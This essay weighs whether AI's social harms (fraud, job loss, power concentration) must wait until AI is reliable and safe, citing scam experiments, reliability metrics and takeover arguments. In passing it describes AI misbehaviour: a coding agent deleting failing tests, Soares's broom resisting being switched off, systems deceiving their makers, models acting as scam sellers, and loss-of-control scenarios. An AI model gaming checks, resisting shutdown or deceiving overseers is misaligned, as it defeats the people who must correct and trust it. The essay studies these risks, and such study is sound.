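# Whether the Social Harms of AI Depend on AI First Being Reliable and Safe

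## What the question asks

General-purpose AI systems write text and software, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer for almost any user. Some worries about them are about whether they work dependably and how much damage they do when they fail. Others are about harm to society, through fraud and other misuse, lost jobs, and income and power becoming concentrated among fewer people. People who work on AI disagree about which worries to address first. Some think the social harms become a priority only once general systems meet a minimum standard of reliability and safety, while others think these harms arrive, or need attention, before then.

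Fraud seems to be a harm that AI can cause without first being reliable and safe. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten widely available models play the seller in a common online-marketplace scam, with the same model playing the buyer each time. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations, or 61%. The experiment cost at most $18, or about 1.5 cents per conversation and 2.5 cents per payment. Because the buyers were models, the 61% is not an estimate of how many people would pay. The cost matters more, because a failed conversation loses the fraudster almost nothing. Nobody has to check the successes either, since the fraudster can see whether the money has arrived. There is also a little evidence from real people. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, one human and one secretly an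 AI agent. At the end, 46% installed a harmless app when the AI partner asked, compared with 18% when the human partner asked.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audit questions about real, anonymised patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The best system got 76.1% right, and every system too often gave a definite answer when it should have deferred. The researchers chose an unusually large share of unclear cases, so scores on everyday files might be higher. Still, if a hospital knows its agent is wrong about a quarter of the time but can't tell which answers are wrong, it has to have a clinician check every file.

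People thinking of the hospital will say that most of AI's effects on society, good and bad, won't come until the systems work, while those thinking of the fraudster will say that the harm has already begun.

### The terms

A general system is an AI model or agent that people can use for many kinds of tasks, unlike one built for a single purpose, such as playing chess. An agent is a system that takes actions over several steps with little supervision.

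Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average, and testers usually measure it as the share of tasks solved. Reliability is how consistently and predictably the system performs when runs, wording or conditions vary. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks ten times over, and each succeeds in half of all attempts. Agent A solves the same 50 tasks every time and fails the other 50 every time. Agent B solves every task in five attempts out of ten, with no pattern to which five. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, and then average over the tasks. Agent A scores 1, because *p* is always either 1 or 0. Agent B scores 0, because *p* is always one half. An office could hand Agent A its 50 good tasks and keep the rest for people. It could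 hand Agent B nothing without checking all of it. The two agents are equally capable, and only one is reliable. (In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy and small ones in reliability.)

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defines alignment, roughly, as a system trying to do what its designers or users intend. A system can be reliable without being aligned. For example, a coding agent might respond to failing software tests by deleting them, on every run and however the programmer words the request. Its behaviour would be consistent and predictable, but neither the developer nor the user would want it. The definition is also hard to apply when designers and users intend different things. A model that runs a scam on request is doing what its user intends, but probably not what its designers intend. *The Singapore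 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that the literature contains many definitions of alignment, some of them incompatible, and that much current research settles for making AI behave "as intended", which leaves open whose intention counts.

Safety means keeping the harm a system does within acceptable bounds. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that AI developers confuse this with alignment. In safety engineering, a machine that does exactly what its makers specified can still be unsafe if what they specified hurts people or property around it. The scam agent is an example. Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" more narrowly, for how often an agent breaks its operating rules and how bad the consequences are, and they exclude deliberate attacks. They also keep safety out of their average reliability score, because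 an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a high average.

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. Distributional effects are changes in who receives income, wealth and power. These changes can occur without bad intent or malfunction. For example, a system that does bookkeeping cheaply, honestly and well may still put bookkeepers out of work.

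A minimum standard is a level of reliability and safety that a system must reach before some further step, such as release to the public or unsupervised use. The US aviation regulator, for example, aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the bar for AI agents should rise with their independence, so it should be higher for automation, where output takes effect unchecked, than for augmentation, where a person checks it first. Whether an agent is reliable enough therefore depends on how it is used. One that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant but unacceptable when its output goes unchecked.

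### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that addressing the social harms of AI should wait until AI is reliable and safe may be making a claim about causes, effort or survival.

The *dependence claim* is that a given harm can't occur at scale until systems are reliable enough. The *priority claim* is that money, research time and political attention should go first to reliability and safety. The *mootness claim* is that nothing else will matter if AI escapes human control, so fraud and unemployment are irrelevant until people have dealt with that danger.

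Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung clearly state a version of the dependence claim for an extreme case, a catastrophe in which somebody seizes power using artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that outdoes people at virtually all intellectual work. Such a plot seems to require a system at least partly aligned with the plotter, because an operator who can't steer the system can't use it to set up a dictatorship. This is plausible, but it doesn't carry over to misuse in general. The argument concerns alignment more than reliability, and a single mistake could ruin a takeover. A swindler who can tolerate hundreds of failed conversations needs much less from the system. The dependence claim could easily be true of coups and false of petty fraud, so anyone who asserts it has to say which harm they mean.

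The mootness claim rests on what researchers call loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts find this implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. Because the mootness claim is conditional, it doesn't establish the priority claim unless we also know how likely loss of control is and whether another year of work would make it less likely. It also has no bearing on when fraud or job losses begin, and it concerns control rather than everyday dependability. A hospital agent that misreads a quarter of its files is unreliable and perhaps dangerous to patients, but it hasn't escaped human control. A system able to evade its overseers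 for months would have to be good at carrying out long plans, so progress on reliability might even give systems one of the abilities they would need to escape.

### The order of causes and the order of work

Even if a social harm can't occur until AI systems are reliable, work on it may need to start before then, because remedies take time.

Let *R* be the date on which systems reach the minimum standard, *D* the delay between that date and the harm, and *L* the time it takes to prepare a remedy. Work on the remedy has to start by *R* + *D* − *L*, which is before *R* whenever *L* is longer than *D*. Suppose, for example, that employers start replacing staff one year after dependable agents go on sale, and that a government needs three years to legislate for wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who take worse-paid jobs. The dependence claim is then true of these job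 losses, but the government still has to begin two years before the systems are ready.

In practice nobody knows *R*, and starting early carries risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too soon may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A wage-insurance scheme written for clerks, for example, would be of little use if the first large losses fell on programmers. The risk of choosing a poor remedy is a respectable reason for delay, but the dependence claim does not strengthen it. Bengio and colleagues also write that managing loss of control could require substantial preparation in advance, although its likelihood, nature and timing are all uncertain. Anyone who accepts this reasoning for loss of control has little basis for rejecting it for mass unemployment just because mass unemployment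 hasn't happened yet.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier, because they produce systems that obey their operators better. If they are right, defences against misuse need to be in place by the time alignment succeeds, so this kind of dependence is a reason to work on misuse earlier.

A person can also hold the priority claim without the dependence claim. They may accept that AI-assisted fraud is common today and still put reliability first because they think each hour of work does more good there. Showing that a social harm already exists weakens one argument for addressing it later, but other arguments remain.

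### When safety already includes refusing

Some definitions of safety already include preventing misuse, which is another problem for the proposal to deal with safety first and misuse afterwards.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) restricts safety to avoiding unintended harm. On that definition, misuse lies outside the minimum standard, so it is coherent to address it second. A system could fully meet the standard and still follow a swindler's instructions. Bengio and colleagues define a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". On their definition, a system that follows a swindler's instructions hasn't met the standard, so some of the work on misuse can't be left until later. Robustness may sound like a branch of reliability, but it can also cover misuse. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts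 resistance to users who try to trick a model into harmful output as part of robustness.

The circle is only partial, because refusing harmful requests is only part of preventing misuse. In Squire's test, one model, Grok 4.7, refused in all 120 of its conversations. Across the ten models, 196 conversations ended in a refusal or a warning to the buyer. In another 188, the model stayed in the seller's role but agreed that the buyer didn't have to pay anything until delivery. This protected the buyer just as well, but a count of refusals would miss it.

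Refusal also misses harm that looks innocent as it develops. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-scam dialogues through popular safety filters, which flagged none of them, probably because each line of friendly conversation is harmless on its own. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) makes a similar argument about agents. Withholding a harmful text prevents the harm because the text itself is the harm, but refusing whatever actions look suspicious blocks legitimate work and lets through dangerous actions that lack the usual signs. Much misuse prevention therefore has to happen outside the model, in banks, marketplaces and police forces, and no standard for AI systems will provide it. Refusing harmful requests does nothing for the bookkeepers, because asking an AI to do the books is a legitimate request.

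### What would count as evidence

The three claims answer to different findings.

| Claim | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The harm stays rare while systems are error-prone, and grows once they pass some level of reliability | The harm is already common with error-prone systems, and would be rarer without them |
| Priority | Work on reliability also shrinks the social harms, or early remedies turn out to fit the wrong harm | Remedies take longer to prepare than the harm takes to arrive, or the two kinds of work draw on different people and money |
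| Mootness | Loss of control would be total and permanent, and present work can lower the odds of it | Partial or recoverable losses are likelier, or neglected social harms themselves raise the odds |

Theory can show which claims follow from which, and controlled tests can show what systems do under set conditions. Case reports can show that a harm has happened, but not how often. Employment and income data can show the size of a change, but rarely its cause. Surveys can show what experts and the public believe, and laws and company policies can show what institutions prioritize, which may not be what they should prioritize.

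Assessing the dependence claim also requires a figure for "at scale". In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the judgements of 272 experts, one anonymous participant wrote that AI financial scams already cost more than $20 billion a year, the study's threshold for a catastrophe. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites the FBI's complaint centre, which counted about 4,400 investment-fraud complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million, or roughly $144,000 each. The first figure, some thirty times the second, is one person's estimate of a worldwide total, whereas the FBI's covers one type of fraud in one country, and only victims who came forward and mentioned AI. Neither figure separates out the losses that would not have happened without AI, which are the ones relevant to the dependence claim.

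## Arguments about which problem comes first

Nate Soares argued for the safety-first view in a talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017). At the time, he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies how to control very capable AI. People often ask what happens if bad actors get hold of advanced AI, and how it will affect employment and the distribution of wealth. Soares thought both questions were important, but relevant only if researchers first bring general AI systems up to "a minimum level of reliability and safety".

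Soares had in mind machines that outdo people at scientific research. The claim is much harder to defend for the chatbots and agents that companies now sell, since fraudsters can already use them. Most arguments on both sides are about the more powerful machines.

### Control before ownership

Soares's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows how to make a very capable AI system pursue the goal its operator has in mind.
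2. Without that knowledge, such a system causes a disaster no matter who operates it.
3. Who operates the system, and who profits from it, matters only if the answer changes what happens.
4. So people should work on control first, and turn to those questions once a well-meaning operator could get a good result.

Soares illustrates the problem with the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which Mickey Mouse sets to filling a cauldron. The broom might run a program that scores outcomes only by whether the cauldron is full, and picks the action with the highest expected score. Once the cauldron looks full, the program might assign a 99.9% probability that it is. Another bucket could raise that probability slightly, in case there is a leak. The score includes no penalty for a wet floor, so the broom would keep pouring and cause a flood, whether its owner was kind or cruel. Switching it off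 would lower the expected score, so a capable enough broom would also stop Mickey from doing that.

Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, expects powerful AI to kill everybody, and writes in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". Engineers normally learn from their failures, but Yudkowsky argues that the first serious failure of a powerful enough system would leave nobody to learn from it. Arguing beforehand about how to divide the benefits would then be a waste of time. In a January 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes how people who think this way react when someone asks whom AI should be aligned with. They answer that everyone is about to die, and that the questioner is fighting over a "poisoned banana" that would poison whoever won it.

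Carlsmith partly agrees. In *Game of Thrones*, Queen Cersei stays out of the war against an army of the dead so that her family will keep the throne afterwards, and Carlsmith thinks nobody should behave like that if the army is really coming. But Carlsmith also sees a difficulty in the reasoning behind the alarm. Yudkowsky holds that human value is fragile, meaning that an AI that pursues a slightly wrong goal with enormous power would produce a nearly worthless future. A slightly wrong goal leads to the same familiar choices as the right one, but a powerful optimiser considers options far beyond those, where the two goals lead to different choices. The difficulty is that people's values differ too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky counts as the loss of almost everything worth having.

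If such small differences ruin the future, it matters enormously which person an obedient AI obeys. If they don't, perhaps small errors in an AI's goals are also survivable, which would weaken the second premise. Carlsmith offers this only as a clue, because an AI's goals might differ from anyone's far more than people's goals differ from each other's. Ownership would also make no difference if everyone were dead. The reply shows that ownership would matter a great deal once people could control AI, but it leaves open how much attention ownership deserves now.

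The minimum standard in *AGI Ruin* is also strangely low. Yudkowsky would accept a system that performs one very large engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Someone who accepts his whole argument still has no reason to prioritize reducing an AI office assistant's error rate over preventing fraud.

Yudkowsky also thinks that the builders of the first controllable system would have to use it to stop everybody else from building an uncontrollable one. He expects that about two years after the leading group becomes able to destroy the world, five other groups will be able to as well. A group that could shut down all its rivals' AI research would be more powerful than most governments. If he is right, the question of who is in charge will become urgent as soon as somebody solves alignment, and there will be no calm period afterward to settle it.

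### Training, deployment and diffusion

A simple model of AI development seems to support the same order. A company trains a system and releases it to users, and then the system spreads through the economy. Misalignment arises in training, when the system acquires goals its makers didn't intend. Misuse arises after release, and wider effects, such as unemployment and the handing over of decisions to machines, arise as the system spreads. Anyone who explains these stages in turn will naturally introduce misuse by assuming that we can train aligned systems, and unemployment by assuming that we have also stopped misuse.

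The assumptions only keep the explanation simple, so they don't imply that misuse and unemployment must wait for alignment. A textbook on road traffic assumes that the bridges will stay up, but that doesn't mean traffic jams must wait until every bridge is sound.

The model is too linear in other ways. A weak system can help a criminal long before any system is strong enough to escape its makers, so serious misuse could come before serious misalignment. The stages also overlap, because a company trains its next system while customers use the current one. Competition affects all the stages at once, since it gives companies a reason to shorten their tests, loosen their rules for users and sell automation to anyone who wants it. The harms can also look alike, because a misaligned system and a human attacker might both attack the same power grid. The model is useful for sorting risks, but it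 doesn't show when they will arise.

### One repair for many harms

A more practical argument for starting with the AI systems is that one improvement can reach many users. A handful of companies build the leading models. If one of them finds a way to make its model flag uncertain answers, hospitals, banks and law firms all get the improvement in the same week. Helping displaced workers, however, requires separate laws in every country. If many harms come from the same few models, work on those models should do more good than the same amount of work on a single harm.

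Repairing a model reduces harms caused by its faults, but it does not help bookkeepers who lose their jobs to a system that works. It can also fail to reduce misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that more obedient systems make catastrophic misuse easier. Some repairs therefore reduce more harms than others.

Work on today's social problems may also help with controlling later systems. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Stephen Casper, who works on AI safety, discussed this in a pair of posts. Christiano wrote that alignment is distinct from its near-term applications. Companies were using alignment techniques to make models extremely cautious and inoffensive, and he worried that people annoyed by those models would turn against alignment itself. Casper did not dispute this. Christiano also wrote that using the techniques on existing systems could ground research that might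 help prevent an AI takeover, and Casper wanted much more emphasis on this point.

Casper gives three reasons for safety researchers to take harms short of extinction seriously. First, these harms matter in themselves. Second, solving them would produce tools that could be useful later. Safe self-driving cars would require better ways of detecting unusual situations, and good recommendation systems would require better ways of distinguishing what people want from what they seem to want. Regulating AI weapons or faked images would create laws and precedents that might obstruct riskier systems. Third, the people who work on these problems could be allies, but safety researchers put them off by dismissing their concerns.

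The point about tools is convincing for robustness and law. It is weaker for unemployment, which Casper lists among the near-term problems without suggesting how solving it would help anyone learn to control AI. Yudkowsky would object that many of the worst problems, such as a system behaving well to deceive its makers, appear only at high levels of ability, so practice on weaker systems could miss them. On the question of allies, one commenter replied to Casper that the people building AI see many critics of its present harms as scolds, and that safety researchers might do better to keep their distance from those critics. Casper mentions several conversations with people who felt dismissed, and the commenter offers only an impression of the builders, so neither gives much evidence about which group's goodwill matters more.

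### Upheaval before superintelligence

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023), a four-paragraph commentary from a US think tank, puts the economic problem first. It runs as follows:

1. AI that can match human experts will arrive before superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human.
2. Expert-level AI is enough to transform the economy faster than existing institutions can cope with.
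3. People will need those same institutions to manage superintelligence.
4. So if the world handles superintelligence badly, the likely reason is that it first handled the economic upheaval badly.

The second premise relies on the Solow model, a standard account of economic growth in which output depends on labour and on capital such as buildings and machines. Doubling both doubles output. In a common textbook version, where a third of income goes to the owners of capital, doubling labour alone raises output by about 59% (a factor of 2^(2/3)). A company can run as many copies of an AI worker as it can find computers for, so the supply of labour could grow into the billions, and capital would become the bottleneck. The commentary describes a scenario in which thousands of years of economic history happen in a couple of months.

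MIRI would dispute the first two premises together. MIRI's *The Problem* points out that AI systems for the board game Go went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest within about a year. If general AI goes from below human ability to above it that quickly, superintelligence might arrive before employers have changed much. But Go is a poor guide to the economy, because winning at it doesn't require anyone to build data centres or rewrite contracts. For several years companies have sold general systems that beat experts at some tasks and fail at others, so there does seem to be a period in which institutions have to adapt. That period has been much longer than the couple of months the commentary describes, which makes the upheaval less frightening but gives governments more time to respond.

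The third premise needs more support than the commentary gives it. A government facing mass unemployment and riots might well neglect AI oversight, or it might regulate AI much more strictly because angry voters demanded it. The state of public institutions may not matter much if control turns out to be mostly a technical problem that a few laboratories either solve or fail to solve. It would matter more if safety depended on inspections or international agreements, which require functioning governments.

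A billion AI workers would be of little use if somebody had to check everything they did, so this upheaval probably depends on reliable systems. The Foundation's argument is therefore compatible with the dependence claim, but it conflicts with the priority claim because the Foundation treats preparing for the upheaval as part of preparing for superintelligence.

### Bargaining power

A related argument is that ordinary people should settle how to share the income from AI while employers and governments still need them. Employers pay and listen to workers partly because they need their labor, and governments need people who work and pay taxes. If AI takes over most work, ordinary people may have little left to bargain with.

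Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* that as AI increases the supply of skills that used to be scarce, those skills lose value and workers lose bargaining power, while investors, whose wealth comes from ownership, are largely unaffected. They also draw on Kulveit and colleagues (2025), who describe gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence without any AI revolt. Replacing human labour could weaken the control people have through votes and purchases, and the influence they have because institutions can't run without them.

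The textbook economy from the previous argument shows how large the shift could be. If AI workers that are perfect substitutes for people increase the supply of labour tenfold while capital stays the same, output rises to 4.6 times its old level, but each worker's wage falls by 54%. Human workers' share of all income falls to a tenth of what it was, from two thirds to about 7%. If capital then grows tenfold as well, wages return to their original level, but the human workers' share stays at about 7%, because the economy is ten times larger and the rest of the income goes to whoever owns the capital and the AI workers. The example exaggerates, since no AI system is yet a perfect substitute for a person across the whole economy. But it shows that people could keep their wages and still lose most of their share of income.

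Some economists would reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Even if AI is better at every task, its owners would earn more by using it where its lead is greatest and leaving the rest to people. That is a good reason to expect some trade between people and the owners of AI, but it doesn't guarantee people a decent wage, let alone a strong position in negotiations. Pensioners are a better counterexample to the bargaining argument, because most have stopped working and politicians still court them. Their influence comes from votes, so anyone making the bargaining argument has to explain why votes would stop giving people influence. One possible explanation is that a government funded by a few AI companies would depend less on its citizens, as governments funded by oil often do.

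One difficulty with the conclusion is that if workers lose their power, whoever gains it can repeal what the workers negotiated. A law promising everyone a monthly payment would be easy to cancel, while widely held shares in AI companies might be harder to take back. People who accept the argument therefore have a reason to prefer arrangements that would survive a change in who holds power. Hazra and colleagues' recommendations include support for displaced workers and royalties for people whose writing or art is used to train AI, but neither would obviously survive such a change.

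Hazra and colleagues also point out that employers can automate a job before the system is ready, out of haste or because competitors are doing it. The dependence claim leaves this out. An employer needs to believe that the system is reliable enough, but can believe this before it is true. A manager who wrongly believes that a system can replace the nurses may still dismiss them. Hazra and colleagues cite a 21% fall in online job posts for writing and coding after the release of ChatGPT, which made plenty of mistakes at the time.

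### Whose orders

Even if researchers solve alignment, somebody still has to decide whose orders the systems follow. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* gives the example of a household robot that serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. The robot can't please all of them, however well it understands their wishes.

The problem is more alarming at a large scale. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that whoever controls all the AIs in the future "does not need humans". If one to five companies each run a million copies of up to three leading models, around ten minds might decide almost everything. Kokotajlo asks who gets to choose those minds' values. At present nobody does, because nobody has solved alignment. Soares could use this to argue for working on alignment first, but those one to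 five companies will already own the systems by the time somebody solves it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, lists both takeover by AI and takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as dangers.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Herd, 2024) describes how obedient AI systems could lead to catastrophe. The people in charge of AI projects like power, and obedience is probably easier to build than good values, so the first very powerful systems will follow orders. Unless somebody prevents it, more and more groups will acquire one. Each system can improve itself, and whoever attacks first will probably win. Decent people will hesitate to attack, which gives the advantage to the worst person who has one.

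The number of owners matters a great deal. If each has a 1% chance per year of attacking, independently of the others, the chance of a decade without an attack is about 40% with nine owners and less than 1% with fifty. Herd thinks the world might survive a handful of owners for a while, and notes that it has so far survived nine nuclear powers. That record suggests that 1% may be too high for governments that fear retaliation, although a self-improving AI might make a surprise attack more tempting.

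One commenter pointed out that if attacking first really wins, a well-meaning group could use the same advantage to stop the spread of these systems. Herd agreed that this was possible, but replied that it could be bloody and that good people might delay until somebody worse acted. After the discussion, Herd hoped that the first people with such a system would see the danger and declare a worldwide moratorium.

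Herd works on alignment and thinks it is probably solvable, at least in the sense of building systems that follow instructions, but was unsure about continuing that work until the likely consequences were clearer. This nearly reverses Soares's order, because progress on alignment becomes a reason to deal with the politics first.

Soares's supporters can answer that alignment is still necessary, because without it there would be no obedient systems to fight over. That is true, but something can be necessary without being a separate first step. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* compares alignment to a good marriage or peace between countries, which people have to maintain and renegotiate without ever finishing. If alignment is like that, people who put off the question of ownership until alignment is solved may never get to it.

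### Racing out of distrust

Fear of misuse can also make accidents more likely. A developer who expects rivals to abuse powerful AI, and considers itself more trustworthy, has a reason to build it first, even if it is neither greedy nor careless. Hurrying leaves less time for safety work. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces a May 2015 email to Elon Musk in which Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI later that year, used similar reasoning. He wrote that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it therefore seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. One email isn't enough to establish how much this belief drove OpenAI's later decisions.

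In an invented example, two laboratories, A and B, are trying to build the same powerful system. Full testing leaves a 10% chance of a catastrophic accident, and hurrying raises this to 20%. If both work at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of finishing first. If only one hurries, it has a 70% chance. The people at A think there is a 50% chance of disaster if B finishes first, mostly because B would misuse the system.

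| | B tests fully | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 30% | 38% |
| A hurries | 29% | 35% |

The table shows the chance of disaster as A sees it. Whatever B does, A is better off hurrying. If B thinks the same about A, both hurry. Each still has an even chance of winning, but the chance of an accident doubles from 10% to 20%. If A trusted B as much as itself, and so worried only about accidents, it would do better to test fully whatever B does.

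The fear of misuse and the fear of accidents conflict mainly over speed. Outside audits, licences, protection against theft and systems that resist users' attempts to trick them help against both dangers. Like fear of misuse, Yudkowsky's view that a careful group must stop all the others could persuade a laboratory that it has to be first. In both cases, distrust of the other groups drives the race. Agreements that let competitors check each other's work would reduce that distrust, and negotiating them is political work that has to happen before the systems are finished.

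### How much depends on the odds

Estimates of the danger differ widely. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at over 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. MIRI also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers, who suggested 10% over 20 years as a reasonable figure for governments and at another time put the risk above 50%. Pope gives about 5% in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lacks the evidence its title calls for. These figures cover different periods and conditions, and none comes from a record of past cases.

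Whether safety work or social work adds more value depends on how much each would achieve, as well as on the chance of losing control of AI. Let *p* be the chance of losing control completely, and *V* the value of the future if people keep control. If losing control leaves nothing of value, the expected value of the future is (1 − *p*)*V*. Safety work that lowers *p* by *d* adds *dV*. Social work that improves a future under human control by a fraction *g* adds (1 − *p*)*gV*. Safety work therefore adds more when *d* is greater than (1 − *p*)*g*.

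For example, a sum of money could either lower the chance of losing control by one percentage point or make a controlled future 3% better. At MIRI's 90%, the safety work adds 1% of *V* and the social work adds 0.3%. At Pope's 5%, the safety work adds 1% and the social work adds 2.85%. The two are equal when *p* is two thirds. But a high *p* can mean that the problem is very hard. If the same money lowered a 90% risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, the social work would be three times as valuable. Thinking that doom is nearly certain is therefore not enough to conclude that safety research should get the money.

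The mootness claim depends on a high *p*. The social work loses nine tenths of its value if *p* is 90%, but hardly any if *p* is 5%. The priority claim depends less on *p*, because even a 5% chance that eight billion people die amounts to 400 million expected deaths, or more if future generations count. A person can therefore think that AI will probably stay under control and still put safety first. This argument is strongest when the social harms are temporary, such as a decade of unemployment, and weaker when they include a permanent dictatorship, which could spoil the future for as long as extinction would.

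The arguments about bargaining power and about who gives the orders don't depend on a high chance of losing control. They become more pressing as that chance falls, because if AI stays under control, somebody will be controlling it. Herd's scenario even begins with alignment solved. The argument from repairs that spread depends on how many present harms come from faults in the models, and hardly at all on *p*.

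If the institutions-first argument is right, *d* and *g* are not separate. If mass unemployment makes governments worse at overseeing AI, preparing for it improves life under human control and also lowers *p*. In the example above, at 90% risk, social work would match the safety work if it lowered *p* by 0.7 of a percentage point in addition to its other benefits. The higher the risk, the more this reduction in *p* matters compared with the direct benefit, so even a pessimist could have a reason to start with the economy.

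Racing to build advanced AI makes sense only to developers who think their own system will probably stay under control. MIRI estimates that the winner of the race would die along with everyone else, so a developer who believed this would expect to gain nothing by winning.

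## How much reliability each harm needs

How reliable a system must be before someone can profit from it depends mainly on how much that person loses when it makes a mistake. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how widely the required reliability can vary, but it doesn't estimate any real threshold.

Let *p* be the chance that the system does a task right, *g* the gain if it does, *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches, *c* the cost of checking one output, and *a* the cost of one attempt.

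### Checked and unchecked work

Suppose an insurance office uses AI to settle claims. The office gains $10 from each claim settled correctly and loses $990 on each uncaught error. Running the system costs very little, so *a* hardly matters.

If nobody checks the output, the office makes *pg* − (1 − *p*)*L* per claim on average. It profits only when *p* exceeds *L*/(*g* + *L*), which is 99%. At 98%, the office loses $10 a claim.

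Suppose an employee checks every output, at a cost *c* of $2, and discards the wrong ones. If the employee catches every error, the office makes *pg* − *c* per claim, which is positive when *p* exceeds *c*/*g*, or 20%. A system that is right half the time would therefore make money when used for augmentation, with an employee checking its work, but would lose a lot of money when used for automation.

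Above 99%, the office could stop checking and still make money, but it would make more by continuing until reliability reaches about 99.8%. A check costs *c* = $2 and prevents an average loss of (1 − *p*)*L*, so stopping is more profitable only when *p* exceeds 1 − *c*/*L*. If better tools cut the cost of a check to 20 cents, the threshold rises to 99.98%. Cheaper checks therefore keep a person in the process for longer, though with less to do.

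The 20% threshold holds only if the employee catches every error. If the employee overlooks one error in ten, the system must be right about 93% of the time for the office to break even, because each overlooked error costs $990. We can therefore infer little about a use's safety from the label "augmentation" unless we also know how well people check the system's work.

The cost of checking depends on how predictable the errors are. Suppose the office settles 1,000 claims and all the errors are among 100 that the system marked as uncertain. The employee needs to check only those 100, which costs $200 instead of $2,000. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that the share of output a person must still inspect matters more commercially than accuracy. It also warns against calculating that share in hindsight. A firm has to choose its cutoff for "uncertain" on a pilot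 sample and then apply it to new work, where the cutoff will miss some errors.

A single *p* for a whole system can also mislead. One model in *The Checking Problem* got 92.7% right across all the office workflows but only 31.9% on reconciling accounts. An office that bought it because of the average would find it far less reliable at reconciling accounts than expected.

### What a fraudster needs

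A fraudster whose message nobody believes loses only the cost of sending it. If each attempt costs *a* and has probability *p* of bringing in *g*, the average profit per attempt is *pg* − *a*, so fraud is profitable when *p* exceeds *a*/*g*. If an attempt costs one cent and a success brings in $1,000, the fraudster breaks even with one success in 100,000 attempts.

One cent is about right for the AI's part of the work, since Squire's simulated scams cost 1.5 cents per conversation. A real fraudster also has to find victims, open accounts, move the money and risk arrest. If these add a dollar to each attempt, the break-even point rises a hundredfold to about one success in 1,000, which is still far below any success rate the insurance office could use. Anything else that makes an attempt more expensive raises the break-even point further, however good the system is.

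Some attackers need only one success, such as one employee who gives away a password. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance of success per attempt. If *p* is 1%, 500 attempts give a 99.3% chance of at least one success. A system that fails 99 times out of 100 can therefore be effective for this attacker, even though it would be useless to almost any employer.

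More reliable systems would still make the problem worse. If each attempt costs one cent and one in 100,000 succeeds, fraud pays only when victims lose at least $1,000 each. If one in 1,000 succeeds, a loss of $10 is enough, so many more people become worth defrauding. Contrary to the dependence claim, this kind of misuse can start causing harm before AI is reliable, although reliability may strongly affect how large the harm gets.

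### Long operations

Other kinds of misuse are more like the insurance office. A hacker may have to break into a network, find the right files and copy them without setting off an alarm. If all *k* steps of an operation have to succeed, and each does so with probability *q*, the operation succeeds with probability *q*^*k*.

| Chance of success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
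| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9% would make little difference to a ten-step task, but a hundred-step operation would go from probably failing to probably succeeding.

Economists know this multiplication from *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993). The theory is named after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of other components. In Kremer's model, a worker's skill is the average share of the product's value that remains after they do their task. Expected output is proportional to all the workers' skills multiplied together, so one careless worker can waste the work of all the others. A firm can't make up for low skill by hiring more workers, just as a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre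 ones.

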